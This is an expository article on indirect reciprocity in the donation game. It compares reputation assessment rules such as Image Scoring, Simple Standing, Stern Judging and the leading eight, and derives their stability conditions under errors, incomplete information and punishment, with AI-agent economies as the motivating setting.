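# Which reputation assessment rules should AI agents use to judge one another?

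## The donation game, reputations and the four basic assessment rules

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which third parties help an agent because of how it has treated others. It is one of the main explanations for help between strangers in evolutionary game theory, the study of which behaviors spread when agents copy whatever earns the most. An agent that helps gains a good reputation, and agents with good reputations get help, so a helper recovers what it gave up from agents other than the one it helped. This requires the community to have a rule for deciding who is good. Many rules are possible, and cooperation collapses under some of them.

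Biologists and economists built the theory to explain people, but it now also applies to software. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents transact with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging layer of the economy in which agents deal with each other at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee. Many of these agents will be dealing with strangers.

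Suppose two such agents will meet only once, and one asks the other to lend it some computing time. The lender would give up a little, and the borrower would gain much more. If the two had a long future together, the lender could rely on direct reciprocity, where each partner keeps helping as long as the other does and a partner that only takes loses future help. Here the borrower will never have a chance to return the favour or suffer for not returning it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between self-interested agents in which no pair meets twice. It proves that if only the two parties see what happened, the game has a single equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing at any stage), in which everyone always refuses, even if the game never ends. Cooperation becomes possible once the other agents learn of each donor's action,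 provided that agents care enough about their future payoffs.

### The game and its players

The loan is an instance of the donation game, the standard model in this field. A donor either pays a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or refuses, in which case the donor pays nothing and the recipient gets nothing. Let b = 5 and c = 1. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio for its main comparison of rules.

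Suppose each agent acts once as donor and once as recipient. Each agent ends with 4 if all of them help and 0 if all of them refuse. A lone refuser among helpers gets 5, while a lone helper among refusers loses 1. Refusing therefore leaves an agent one unit better off in that round whatever the others do, but if all agents refuse for this reason, each ends with 4 units less than if all had helped.

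Reputations change the calculation because the game is repeated. Agents from a large population play in random pairs, each time with a new partner. Observers see or hear what the donor did and give the donor a reputation, which in the simplest models is either good (G) or bad (B). The recipient's reputation does not change. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, use the usual three strategies for donors: always help, always refuse, and discriminate, which means helping recipients one considers good and refusing those one considers bad. The agents that always refuse are the free riders. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that two reputations also allow a perverse fourth strategy, helping only the bad, and warn that modelers who pick the strategies by hand can misjudge the prospects of cooperation.

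A donor uses an action rule to decide whether to help, and an observer uses an assessment rule to give the donor a new reputation. Together, the two rules make up a social norm, in a narrower sense than the everyday one.

All of this assumes that an agent's reputation stays with it, which is a less safe assumption for software than for people or firms. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that sell services and collect ratings, finds that reputation alone may fail to discipline agents that can cheaply switch identities. The classical theory sets this problem aside by assuming that each agent has one lasting identity.

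### Four entries, four rules

The simplest assessment rules are first-order rules, which depend only on the donor's action. Sigmund (2015) observes in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* that customer ratings on eBay work roughly like this, since a seller's score doesn't depend on the reputations of the customers who rate it. A second-order rule also depends on the recipient's reputation, so refusing to help a known defector can count differently from refusing to help an honest agent.

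A donor can help (C) or refuse (D), and the recipient's reputation can be good (G) or bad (B), so a second-order rule has four entries. They are listed from here on in the order R(G, C), R(G, D), R(B, C), R(B, D), where R(X, A) is the probability that an observer judges the donor good after action A towards a recipient with reputation X. An entry of 1 means the donor gets a good reputation, and 0 means a bad one.

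| Assessment rule | Help good | Refuse good | Help bad | Refuse bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple Standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stern Judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four entries of 0 or 1 give sixteen possible rules, which *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) numbers. The table holds the four that begin with 1, 0. Under all four, a donor becomes good by helping a good recipient and bad by refusing. They differ only in how they judge a donor who meets a bad recipient. Image Scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so helping still makes the donor good and refusing still makes the donor bad. Under Simple Standing, the donor is good either way. Under Stern Judging, the donor is good only if they refuse. Under Shunning, the donor is bad either way.

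The long-standing disagreement over rules is therefore about two numbers. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) still wrote, in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, that it was unclear how to assess those who refuse to help the bad. The numbers can also lie between 0 and 1. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) treats the four rules as the corners of a continuous family. An observer that approves of helping a defector seven times in ten has 0.7 as one of its two numbers, so its rule lies between the corners.

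A short chain of encounters shows how much depends on those two entries. Six agents, K, L, M, N, P and Q, start with good reputations. K always refuses, P always helps, and the rest discriminate. They all share the same opinions and make no mistakes.

1. K refuses L. Under all four rules K is now bad.
2. M meets K and refuses, as a discriminator should. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging this is a justified refusal and M stays good. Under Image Scoring and Shunning M becomes bad.
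3. N meets M. Where M is still good, N helps and stays good. Under Image Scoring and Shunning N sees a bad recipient, refuses, and becomes bad in turn, although neither M nor N has ever turned away an agent in good repute.
4. P meets K and helps. Image Scoring and Simple Standing leave P good, Stern Judging and Shunning make P bad.
5. Q meets P. Under Image Scoring and Simple Standing Q helps and stays good. Under Stern Judging Q refuses and stays good. Under Shunning Q refuses and becomes bad.

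At the end, one agent (K) is bad under Simple Standing, two (K and P) under Stern Judging, three (K, M and N) under Image Scoring, and five under Shunning. Only L, which has never acted as a donor, is still good under Shunning.

Simple Standing does best in this example because it is the most lenient of the four rules, so the example doesn't establish a ranking. Five encounters also cannot show whether K's behaviour benefits it in the long run, or whether agents like P make it easier for agents like K to do well.

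The rules also differ in how a bad agent can regain a good reputation. Under every rule in the table, K can do so by helping a good recipient. Under Shunning this is the only way, and good recipients have become scarce. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a bad agent can also become good by refusing to help another bad agent, which requires no sacrifice. Sigmund calls this odd, and it happens because second-order rules don't take the donor's own past into account. Third-order rules add the donor's reputation, which doubles the cases to eight and raises the number of possible assessment rules to 256. From this set, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa picked out the norms that keep cooperation high and stable when everyone shares the same reputations. These "leading eight" include Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

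### Where the idea came from

The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term indirect reciprocity and argued in the 1980s that moral systems grow out of it. In his account, indirect reciprocity results in "everyone in the group continually being assessed and reassessed". In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden contributed the idea of standing. An agent loses its good standing if it fails to help somebody in good standing, but not if it refuses to help somebody who has lost theirs.

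Economists approached the same problem through repeated games. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) studied self-interested agents that keep changing partners and cooperate because defecting against one brings sanctions from others. In one example, this works even though each agent knows only its own experience. This is compatible with the result by Zhu and colleagues because the example needs a community small enough for bad treatment to pass from victim to victim and return to the agent that began it. Kandori's more general theorem shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically.

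Most of the later work grew out of the model in Nowak and Sigmund (1998), *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Each agent had a score that rose by one when it helped and fell by one when it refused, and it helped only recipients whose scores met its own threshold. In one simulation, 100 agents had 125 random encounters per generation, too few for agents to be repaid by those they had helped. Agents that earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone whose score was zero or higher. When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional random mutations, the population cycled endlessly. Indiscriminate helpers spread by chance among the discriminators, who helped only recipients with high enough scores. Defectors then exploited the indiscriminate helpers, and discriminators later recovered.

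The binary Image Scoring in the table simplifies this model and keeps a flaw that Nowak and Sigmund recognized. A discriminator that refuses to help a low scorer lowers its own score, as M did above. They thought Sugden's standing rule was a good approximation of how indirect reciprocity works, and Simple Standing is the second-order form of that rule.

### Mistakes, and whose opinion counts

The models allow for two kinds of mistake. An execution error occurs when a donor means to help and fails, say because a payment does not go through. In the model of Kessinger and colleagues the reverse never happens: nobody helps by accident. An assessment error occurs when an observer records the opposite of the judgement that its rule prescribes. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, write this as a correction to the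 entries. If μ is the probability of an assessment error, the chance that the donor comes out good is

(1 − μ) × R + μ × (1 − R),

so that with μ = 0.01 an entry of 1 becomes 0.99 and an entry of 0 becomes 0.01.

Suppose both errors have a probability of 1% and a discriminator meets a good recipient. The discriminator gets a good reputation if it helps and the observer judges correctly (0.99 × 0.99), or if it fails to help and the observer misjudges that (0.01 × 0.01), for a total probability of 0.9802. Under any of the four rules, about one discriminator in fifty therefore leaves such an encounter with a bad reputation. Even a population without free riders will always have some bad recipients, which is why the entries for bad recipients matter so much.

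It also matters whether agents share their mistaken judgements. Under public assessment, all agents hold the same opinion of each agent, so they share any mistake. Kessinger and colleagues mention that rapid gossip or a central institution that broadcasts its verdicts could produce this agreement. Under private assessment, each observer keeps its own opinions, so 100 agents need a 100 by 100 grid of reputations, with a row for each observer, instead of a single list of 100. Observers' opinions of the same agent can diverge, and then a refusal that the donor thought justified looks unjustified to an observer with a better opinion of the recipient. As an intermediate case, Kessinger and colleagues divide the population into gossip groups that agree internally but may disagree with one another.

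### What "should" means

Theorists evaluate an assessment rule by what happens to a population that uses it. They do not consider whether a defector deserves to go without help. A rule does well if it sustains a lot of cooperation, keeps free riders from profiting, and withstands mistakes.

Pires and colleagues modelled 100 agents with public reputations, b/c = 5 and both error rates at 1%. The agents switched between the three standard strategies, mostly by imitating those that earned more. Cooperation averaged about 0.96 under Stern Judging, 0.75 under Simple Standing, 0.51 under Image Scoring and 0.24 under Shunning. These figures are specific to this set-up, and the rules rank differently when reputations are private.

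The usual test of whether a norm can resist free riders is evolutionary stability. A norm is evolutionarily stable if rare agents that behave differently earn less than its followers and so do not spread. A rule can pass this test and still work poorly. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* reports that, with public reputations and some noise, Shunning keeps out agents that regard everybody as bad but never reaches full cooperation among its followers.

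The test applies only to a population that already follows the norm and doesn't explain how the population came to follow it, as García and Traulsen note. It also covers only the deviations that the modeller included, and nobody has a complete list of these for commercial software agents, whose workings may never be fully open to inspection. Under public assessment, deviants differ from the rest of the population only in when they help, because a lone agent cannot change an opinion that everybody shares. So a norm that is stable in this sense may still be displaced by agents that use another assessment rule.

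Tolerance of mistakes is harder to reduce to one number, but the chain of encounters shows how much damage one mistake can do. If K had been an honest discriminator whose help failed to arrive, rather than a free rider, it would have looked the same to the others, and Shunning would still have given the same five agents out of six a bad reputation.

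## When following an assessment rule pays

A discriminator that helps a good recipient gives up c now for help it may get later. A norm keeps out free riders only if this trade is worthwhile, and keeps its discriminators only if refusing bad recipients is worthwhile too. Glynatsi and colleagues derive an exact condition for both under public assessment that holds at any error rate.

In the model, a very large population follows one norm and plays so many rounds that the share of good agents settles at a steady level. In each round, an agent is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient.

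### What a good reputation is worth

Suppose two agents follow the norm, one with a good reputation and the other with a bad one. The long-run value of a good reputation, written Δv, is the difference between the total payoffs they can expect from now on. Each total keeps growing over time, but the difference approaches a fixed number because the effect of today's reputation fades.

Under a second-order rule, Δv is easy to work out. Suppose everyone discriminates and help never fails to arrive. With probability ½, an agent is the recipient in its next round. The good agent would then receive b and the bad agent nothing, and both would keep their reputations, so a gap of Δv would still lie ahead. With probability ½ the agent is the donor. Both agents would then treat the recipient identically, since a discriminator looks only at the recipient's reputation. Observers would also judge them identically,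 since a second-order rule ignores the donor's past. The difference between them would be gone. Therefore

Δv = ½ × (b + Δv) + ½ × 0,

which gives Δv = b. In other words, a reputation lasts until the agent's next turn as donor, and on average the agent is a recipient once before then. A good reputation is worth one act of help.

### The two stability conditions

Helping a recipient of reputation X costs c and changes the donor's chance of a good reputation from R(X, D) to R(X, C). Since a good reputation is worth b, discriminating is evolutionarily stable exactly when

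- for good recipients, [R(G, C) − R(G, D)] × b > c
- for bad recipients, [R(B, C) − R(B, D)] × b < c

where the entries already include any assessment errors. The condition for good recipients means that helping them must improve a donor's reputation enough to cover the cost. If it doesn't, free riding pays. The condition for bad recipients means that helping them must not improve a donor's reputation that much, or donors would do better to help everyone.

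The table applies the conditions to the four basic rules, assuming no errors, b = 5 and c = 1. Its last two columns show what a donor gains in the long run by helping instead of refusing.

| Assessment rule | R(G, C) − R(G, D) | R(B, C) − R(B, D) | Gain from helping a good recipient | Gain from helping a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 1 | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| Simple Standing | 1 | 0 | +4 | −1 |
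| Stern Judging | 1 | −1 | +4 | −6 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | +4 | −1 |

Discriminating is stable if a donor gains by helping good recipients and loses by helping bad ones. Image Scoring doesn't meet this condition because a donor gains as much from helping a bad recipient as from helping a good one. The other three rules meet it whenever b exceeds c. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, a donor that helps a bad recipient loses only c, while under Stern Judging it also loses a reputation worth b.

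When b is five times c, the difference between the entries has to be above 0.2 for good recipients and below 0.2 for bad ones. These conditions are loose enough that observers could excuse almost four in five refusals of good recipients without making free riding pay.

If both differences equal c/b (setting errors aside), a donor earns the same whatever it does. Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms equalizers. One example is Generous Scoring, under which helping always makes a donor good and refusing makes it good with probability 1 − c/b. Free riders earn as much as donors who follow the norm, so they can spread by chance and the norm is not evolutionarily stable.

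### Stable norms with little cooperation

Both conditions restrict the differences between entries, but not how high the entries are. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that evolutionarily stable norms can have any level of cooperation, including none. If nobody helps anybody, a good reputation brings no benefit, so no assessment rule can make helping beneficial.

Shunning is a less obvious case. To see how much cooperation it produces, let h be the share of agents with a good reputation. A discriminator meets a good recipient with probability h and helps, or meets a bad one with probability 1 − h and refuses. In the steady state,

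h = h × R(G, C) + (1 − h) × R(B, D),

with both kinds of error now included in the entries. If assessment and execution errors each have a probability of 1%, R(G, C) is 0.9802 under all four rules, as calculated earlier. R(B, D) is 0.99 under Stern Judging and Simple Standing but 0.01 under Shunning. The equation gives h = 0.98 for Stern Judging and Simple Standing and h = 0.34 for Shunning. Making the errors rarer does not help Shunning. As long as the two kinds of error are equally common, about a third of the agents are good, however small the error rate.

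The reason becomes clear if one follows a single agent that has acquired a bad reputation by mistake, in a population where everyone else is good. If it is the donor in its next round, it helps a good recipient and recovers with probability R(G, C). If it is the recipient, the donor refuses and becomes bad with probability 1 − R(B, D). Bad reputations die out only if recovery is likelier than contagion, that is, if

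R(G, C) + R(B, D) > 1.

Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing the sum is 2. Under Shunning it is exactly 1, so on average each bad agent creates one more before it recovers.

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) derives a more general version of this condition for norms that are both stable and fully cooperative when errors are rare. It also proves that under such a norm almost all agents must end up with a good reputation. If some agents stayed bad, full cooperation would require donors to help them too, and free riders could then exploit a population that helps everyone. A good donor must also refuse to help a bad recipient, even though it will rarely meet one, because otherwise agents would lose nothing by having a bad reputation.

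### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, checked every norm up to the third order to find those that are both stable and cooperative under public assessment. A donor can help or refuse in each of the four combinations of its own reputation and the recipient's, so there are 16 action rules. Combined with the 256 assessment rules, these form 4,096 norms, and only eight passed. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, note that followers of these eight earn close to the maximum of b − c, the benefit of help minus its cost, even when there are some errors and the benefit is only slightly above the cost.

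The leading eight have four features in common:

- **Maintaining cooperation:** a good donor helps a good recipient and stays good.
- **Identifying defectors:** a donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad, whatever its reputation was.
- **Justified refusal:** a good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good.
- **A way back:** a bad donor helps a good recipient and becomes good.

*The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) describes successful norms as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. These norms need both justified refusal, where a good donor keeps a good reputation after refusing to help a bad recipient, and a way back, where a bad donor regains a good reputation by helping a good recipient. For norms in which bad donors help good recipients, bad reputations die out only if the probabilities of a good reputation after these two acts add up to more than 1. If each probability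 is either 0 or 1, both must be 1.

This leaves three entries free, which gives eight norms. One covers a good donor that helps a bad recipient, and the other two cover encounters between two bad agents. In the table, 1 again means the donor is judged good.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor does when it meets a bad recipient |
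|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Help |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Help |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuse |
| L4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| L5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuse |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| L7 (Staying) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| L8 (Judging) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |

The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor should help another bad agent only if helping restores the donor's reputation and refusing does not. L1 and L2 meet this condition.

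When errors are rare and reputations are public, these differences hardly matter, because two bad agents seldom meet, but they matter more when information is scarce. Podder and colleagues simulated agents on a network that learned an opponent's reputation from the opponent's neighbours, with b = 2 and c = 1, while free riders kept entering the population. With complete and correct information, all eight norms kept cooperation high. When few neighbours had seen an opponent's behaviour, L3 to L6 failed first. In one version of the model, they could not maintain cooperation if fewer than a quarter of the neighbours had seen an interaction, but they came close to full cooperation above 40%. These are the norms that let a bad agent regain a good reputation without helping anyone, by refusing to help another bad agent, which Sigmund found odd.

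### The secondary sixteen

Murase and Hilbe found sixteen more norms, the "secondary sixteen", that are stable and fully cooperative when errors are rare, but only if b is more than 2c. Under these norms, a bad donor refuses even a good recipient, and this refusal makes the donor good again. In the simplest, Forgiver, an agent becomes bad only if it refuses a good recipient while it is good itself. Its next act as a donor makes it good again, whether it helps or refuses.

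A deviant can therefore save the cost of helping, c, twice, once when it refuses a good recipient and again on its next turn as donor, when the norm tells it to refuse. Between those turns it misses one benefit, b, on average, so it loses by deviating only if b exceeds 2c.

Forgiving bad agents this easily does not make up for the higher threshold. In the published version of the paper, *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (2023), Murase and Hilbe calculate that one mistaken bad reputation causes an average of two refusals under the secondary sixteen and one under the leading eight. The bad agent makes the extra refusal on its next turn as donor.

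Murase and Hilbe also let observers give the recipient a new reputation, and here forgiveness does help. Suppose observers using a leading-eight norm consider a bad recipient good again once a good donor has refused it. One mistake then leads to only half a refusal on average, since the agent either acts as donor next and recovers by helping, or acts as recipient and is refused once before being cleared. But b must then exceed 2c, because a bad reputation that ends so soon is less of a deterrent. Murase and Hilbe find throughout that norms that recover from errors quickly need larger benefits to be stable.

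### How much error a norm tolerates

Errors weaken the link between what a donor does and the reputation it gets. Besides assessment errors, with probability μ, and execution errors, with probability μe, Glynatsi and colleagues consider perception errors, in which observers mistake a refusal for help. This happens with probability ε, for instance because a free rider has misreported what it did. Stern Judging is then stable if and only if

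b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε) × (1 − μe) × (1 − 2μ)].

The three factors measure how much a donor's reputation still depends on whether it tries to help a good recipient. Trying to help affects its reputation only if the help arrives, which has probability 1 − μe, and if observers would have noticed a refusal, which has probability 1 − ε. Observers make assessment errors with probability μ, so they judge a helper good with probability 1 − μ and a recognized refuser good with probability μ, a difference of 1 − 2μ.

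Suppose observers mistake 20% of refusals for help, 5% of intended help fails to arrive, and 10% of judgements are reversed. The denominator is then 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.608, so b must be more than 1.64 times c. A ratio of 5 is well above this threshold. At that ratio, with the other two error rates unchanged, following the rule would still be better than free riding even if observers mistook 73% of refusals for help. But if half of judgements are reversed (μ = 1/2), they are random, and no benefit is large enough to make following the rule worthwhile.

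Errors can reduce cooperation despite this stability. In the same example, the steady-state equation gives a cooperation rate of about 81% under Stern Judging and about 83% under Simple Standing. The rate is higher under Simple Standing because an observer who mistakes a justified refusal for help still judges the donor good.

Simple Standing and Stern Judging have the same error bound, although many earlier simulations found Stern Judging the most successful of the leading eight. To explain this, Glynatsi and colleagues compared followers of each norm with deviants using each of the 15 other action rules. Deviants lost more on average under Stern Judging. This fits the earlier table, where a donor who helps a bad recipient loses 6 under Stern Judging and 1 under Simple Standing. The inequalities show whether deviants lose, but not how quickly they disappear from a population.

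Of the leading eight, Staying (L7) is stable over the widest range of error rates. Under Staying, an agent that refuses to help a bad recipient keeps its reputation, so a good reputation can last beyond the agent's next turn as donor and is worth more than b. If a fifth of the agents are bad and μ = 0.1, a good reputation is worth about 1.19b.

### Missing information

Observers' information may also be incomplete without being wrong. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two such cases and finds very different results, although both assume public assessment.

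In one case, nobody sees some of the donors' actions, and those donors keep their old reputations. This makes reputations change more slowly but doesn't affect the stability conditions or the level of cooperation. Suppose observers see one action in four. A donor's choice is then only a quarter as likely to affect its reputation, but the reputation it gets lasts four times as long, so a good one is worth 4b instead of b. The expected reward for helping is still ¼ × 4b = b.

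The cancellation depends on agents staying long enough. Kim and Murase warn that if agents leave after a few rounds, an agent with a bad reputation may have too little time to repair it, and so no reason to help. The cancellation also fails under private assessment, where missed observations cause observers' opinions to diverge.

In the other case, which Kim and Murase call reputation fading, the donor and the observers sometimes lose track of the recipient's reputation and treat it as unknown. Full cooperation then requires donors to help unknown recipients as well as good ones. But this means that a bad agent also gets help whenever its reputation is unknown. If q is the probability that the recipient's reputation is known, a good reputation is worth only q × b, and the requirement becomes

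q × b > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the community has to know the reputations of more than one in five recipients. If b is only 1.5 times c, it has to know those of more than two in three.

Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, had already found this threshold by checking all eight action rules against all 64 assessment rules possible with three kinds of recipient. The three assessment rules that supported full cooperation were extensions of Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning. Shunning qualifies because donors can now regain a good reputation by helping unknown recipients, some of whom are in fact bad. If 1% of assessments are wrong and there are no other errors, only half of the agents are good under Shunning when all reputations are known. According to Kim and Murase's formula, 92% are good when one recipient in ten has an unknown reputation.

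Nakamura and Masuda also considered donors and observers that lose track of recipients independently. A donor may then refuse a recipient it knows to be bad while the observer doesn't know the recipient. If observers disapprove of refusing unknown recipients, discriminators lose reputation for justified refusals. Agents that help everyone don't have this problem and can take over if b/c is too high. Observers can solve the problem by excusing every refusal of an unknown recipient, but this also benefits free riders, so the minimum b/c rises.

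### Paying to punish

Kim and Murase then ask whether donors should do more than refuse. They add a third action, costly punishment, in which the donor pays α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. Donors help good and unknown recipients and punish bad ones. A bad agent whose reputation is known now loses β as well as missing out on b, so stable cooperation is possible if

q × (b + β) > c and q × (b + β) > α.

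If b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 4, the community has to know more than half of the recipients' reputations without punishment, but only slightly more than one in six with it. When other errors are rare, the threat of punishment barely lowers payoffs, because almost everyone has a good reputation and donors hardly ever carry it out.

Punishment helps with perception errors for the same reason. These errors let free riders go unnoticed but don't damage the reputations of cooperative agents. Assessment and execution errors give some cooperative agents bad reputations, and donors then punish agents that have done nothing wrong. With the same payoffs and 20% assessment errors, Kim and Murase's formulas give an average payoff of 0.8 if donors only refuse to help bad recipients and −0.1 if they punish them. Both norms are stable, but the population is worse off with punishment than if nobody ever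 helped.

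## Should refusing to help a defector count against an agent?

The case against Image Scoring has four steps:

1. In the donation game, defecting costs an agent something only if others later refuse to help it.
2. Under Image Scoring, an agent that refuses to help gets a bad reputation, whoever it refused.
3. A bad reputation costs the agent more than helping would have, so a self-interested agent helps everyone, including defectors.
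4. Once enough agents help everyone, defectors receive nearly as much help as anyone else and give none, so they spread.

Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein raised the objection in 2001. They modelled a more complex population structure than Nowak and Sigmund's and found that agents using Sugden's standing rule easily beat image scorers. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once agents make errors, whereas a standing rule makes cooperation evolutionarily stable. Errors matter because a population of discriminators that never made any would contain no defectors to refuse to help.

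### Reputations among discriminators

Suppose that everyone discriminates, reputations are public, and execution and assessment errors each have a probability of 1%. Image Scoring then leaves about 34% of agents in good standing, the same share as Shunning, because the two rules differ only in how observers judge a donor that helps a bad recipient, and discriminators never do that. The steady-state equation from the previous section becomes

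h = 0.9802 × h + 0.01 × (1 − h),

which gives h = 0.336. If observers excuse justified refusals, the 0.01 becomes 0.99 and h rises to 0.980. Help arrives in about 33% of encounters if they condemn these refusals and 97% if they excuse them, although neither population contains a single free rider.

Under Image Scoring, the share of agents with good reputations falls slowly, so a short trial could easily miss the problem. If everyone starts with a good reputation and observers condemn refusals, about 83% of agents still have one after each has been a donor ten times. The share is just under half after fifty turns as donor and 37% after a hundred.

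### Why discriminators give way

The 34% figure depends on agents continuing to discriminate, but under Image Scoring they have a good reason to stop. The table shows average payoffs when b = 5, c = 1, and each agent acts once as donor and once as recipient. It compares the discriminators that make up the population with a rare agent that always helps and a rare agent that always refuses.

| Strategy | Good reputation under Image Scoring | Payoff | Good reputation under Simple Standing | Payoff |
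|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminate | 34% | 1.33 | 98% | 3.88 |
| Always help | 98% | 3.86 | 98% | 3.86 |
| Always refuse | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.14 |

Under Image Scoring, discriminators have no trouble with free riders, which earn almost nothing. Their trouble is with agents that help everyone, which earn nearly three times as much as they do. Such agents will spread. As they do, a good reputation loses value, because agents that help everyone don't look at reputations. If z is the share of discriminators, a good reputation is worth only z × b. Trying to help raises a donor's chance of getting one by 0.9702 (from 0.01 to 0.9802), so helping pays only while

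0.9702 × z × b > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, this requires z to be above 0.206. Helping everyone is the best strategy when more than about one agent in five discriminates, and helping no one is best when fewer do. At the threshold, all three strategies earn the same.

In Sigmund's account, a population of discriminators and unconditional helpers can settle near the point where all earn the same. Cooperation is high there, but free riders do no worse than anyone else, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. Once free riders are common enough, a small drop in the number of discriminators lets the free riders take over. Sigmund concludes that cooperation can last for some time in this model but will eventually break down. Nowak and Sigmund's original simulations kept producing new discriminators by mutation, so they showed cycles rather than a final collapse.

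Excusing justified refusals reverses the order of the top two strategies. Under Simple Standing, discriminators earn 3.88 and unconditional helpers 3.86. The margin is small because the two strategies act differently only when the recipient is bad, and only one recipient in fifty is.

### How much blame is too much

Observers can condemn some refusals to help a defector and excuse others. Under the stability condition for bad recipients, helping a bad agent may give a higher chance of a good reputation than refusing, but the gap must be less than c/b, which is 0.2 with b = 5 and c = 1. Errors blur the difference between the two acts, which raises the limit slightly, to 0.206 if both kinds of error have a probability of 1%.

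The table shows three probabilistic rules. The first two are variants of Simple Standing in which observers excuse only some refusals to help bad recipients. The third is Cautious Scoring, one of the equalizers that Glynatsi and colleagues describe. The gap and the gain exclude errors, but the last column includes them.

| Rule | Help good | Refuse good | Help bad | Refuse bad | Gap for bad recipients | Gain from helping a bad recipient | Good agents among discriminators |
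|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse nine in ten | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 98% |
| Excuse half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 96% |
| Cautious Scoring | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 46% |

Excusing nine in ten refusals to help a defector is enough to keep agents that help everyone from replacing discriminators. If the rule excuses only half, 96% of agents in a population of discriminators are still in good standing, but discriminators earn 3.81 and an agent that helps everyone earns 3.86, so discriminators slowly disappear. Cautious Scoring is exactly at the threshold between these outcomes, so nothing stops the mix of agents from drifting.

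Condemning refusals spreads bad reputations among honest agents and can lead donors to stop discriminating between good and bad agents. The second problem takes much more leniency to prevent. As long as donors keep discriminating, excusing one refusal in ten raises the share of good agents from 34% to 85%. But if helping a bad agent always earns a good reputation and b/c = 5, observers have to excuse more than eight refusals in ten to keep donors discriminating.

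The limit also gets stricter as help becomes more valuable. If the recipient gains fifty times what the donor gives up, the gap has to stay below 0.02. A good reputation is then worth so much that a donor will help a known defector to avoid even a small risk of losing it.

This condition depends only on the difference between the blame for refusing to help a defector and the blame for helping one. Observers can therefore blame refusal as heavily as they like if they blame helping about as heavily, as they do under Shunning.

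### What excusing refusals requires

An observer can excuse a refusal only if it knows what reputation the recipient had at the time. Panchanathan and Boyd describe this in terms of intent, because a standing rule requires some idea of why the donor acted as it did, while image scoring requires knowing only what the donor did. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, argues that this requirement may be too much for people. To tell whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether the recipient's own last refusal was justified, and so on back through earlier encounters. Missing a single encounter can make it impossible to tell. A running score is less affected by gaps, since an agent with a score of +15 will still have a positive score if observers missed a few of its actions.

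This is a serious difficulty for observers that have to reconstruct reputations from a history of actions. It mostly disappears if the community updates public reputations after each encounter, because the observer then needs to look up only one label, the one the recipient had when the donor refused. Suppose M refuses to help K while K has a bad reputation, and K later regains a good one by helping somebody. Anyone who judges M's refusal by K's current reputation will wrongly blame M.

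Excusing refusals also helps free riders gain good standing, since under Simple Standing and Stern Judging they become good whenever they refuse to help another bad agent. This helps them more when there are more bad agents to refuse. In a population of discriminators with 1% errors, a lone free rider is in good standing about 3% of the time, compared with 1% under Image Scoring, and it still earns almost nothing. If half of the population were free riders, about a third of them would be in good standing at any given time under Simple Standing.

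If observers reward any refusal to help a bad recipient, a bad donor can improve its reputation by refusing. Observers can prevent this by also considering the donor's own reputation. Under Staying, the rule that Sasaki and colleagues proposed, a donor that meets a bad recipient keeps the reputation it already had.

A harder objection is that approving refusals to help defectors also hurts agents that have a bad reputation by mistake. If an honest agent's payment fails to arrive and observers blame it, the next donor refuses it with everyone's approval, and nobody has an incentive to find out what happened. But Image Scoring doesn't protect this agent either. Discriminators refuse it under both rules, and under Image Scoring each of them then gets a bad reputation too. The agent would do better under Image Scoring only if donors had stopped discriminating and helped everyone, which would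 protect free riders too. Under Simple Standing, the agent misses one act of help on average before it can clear its name.

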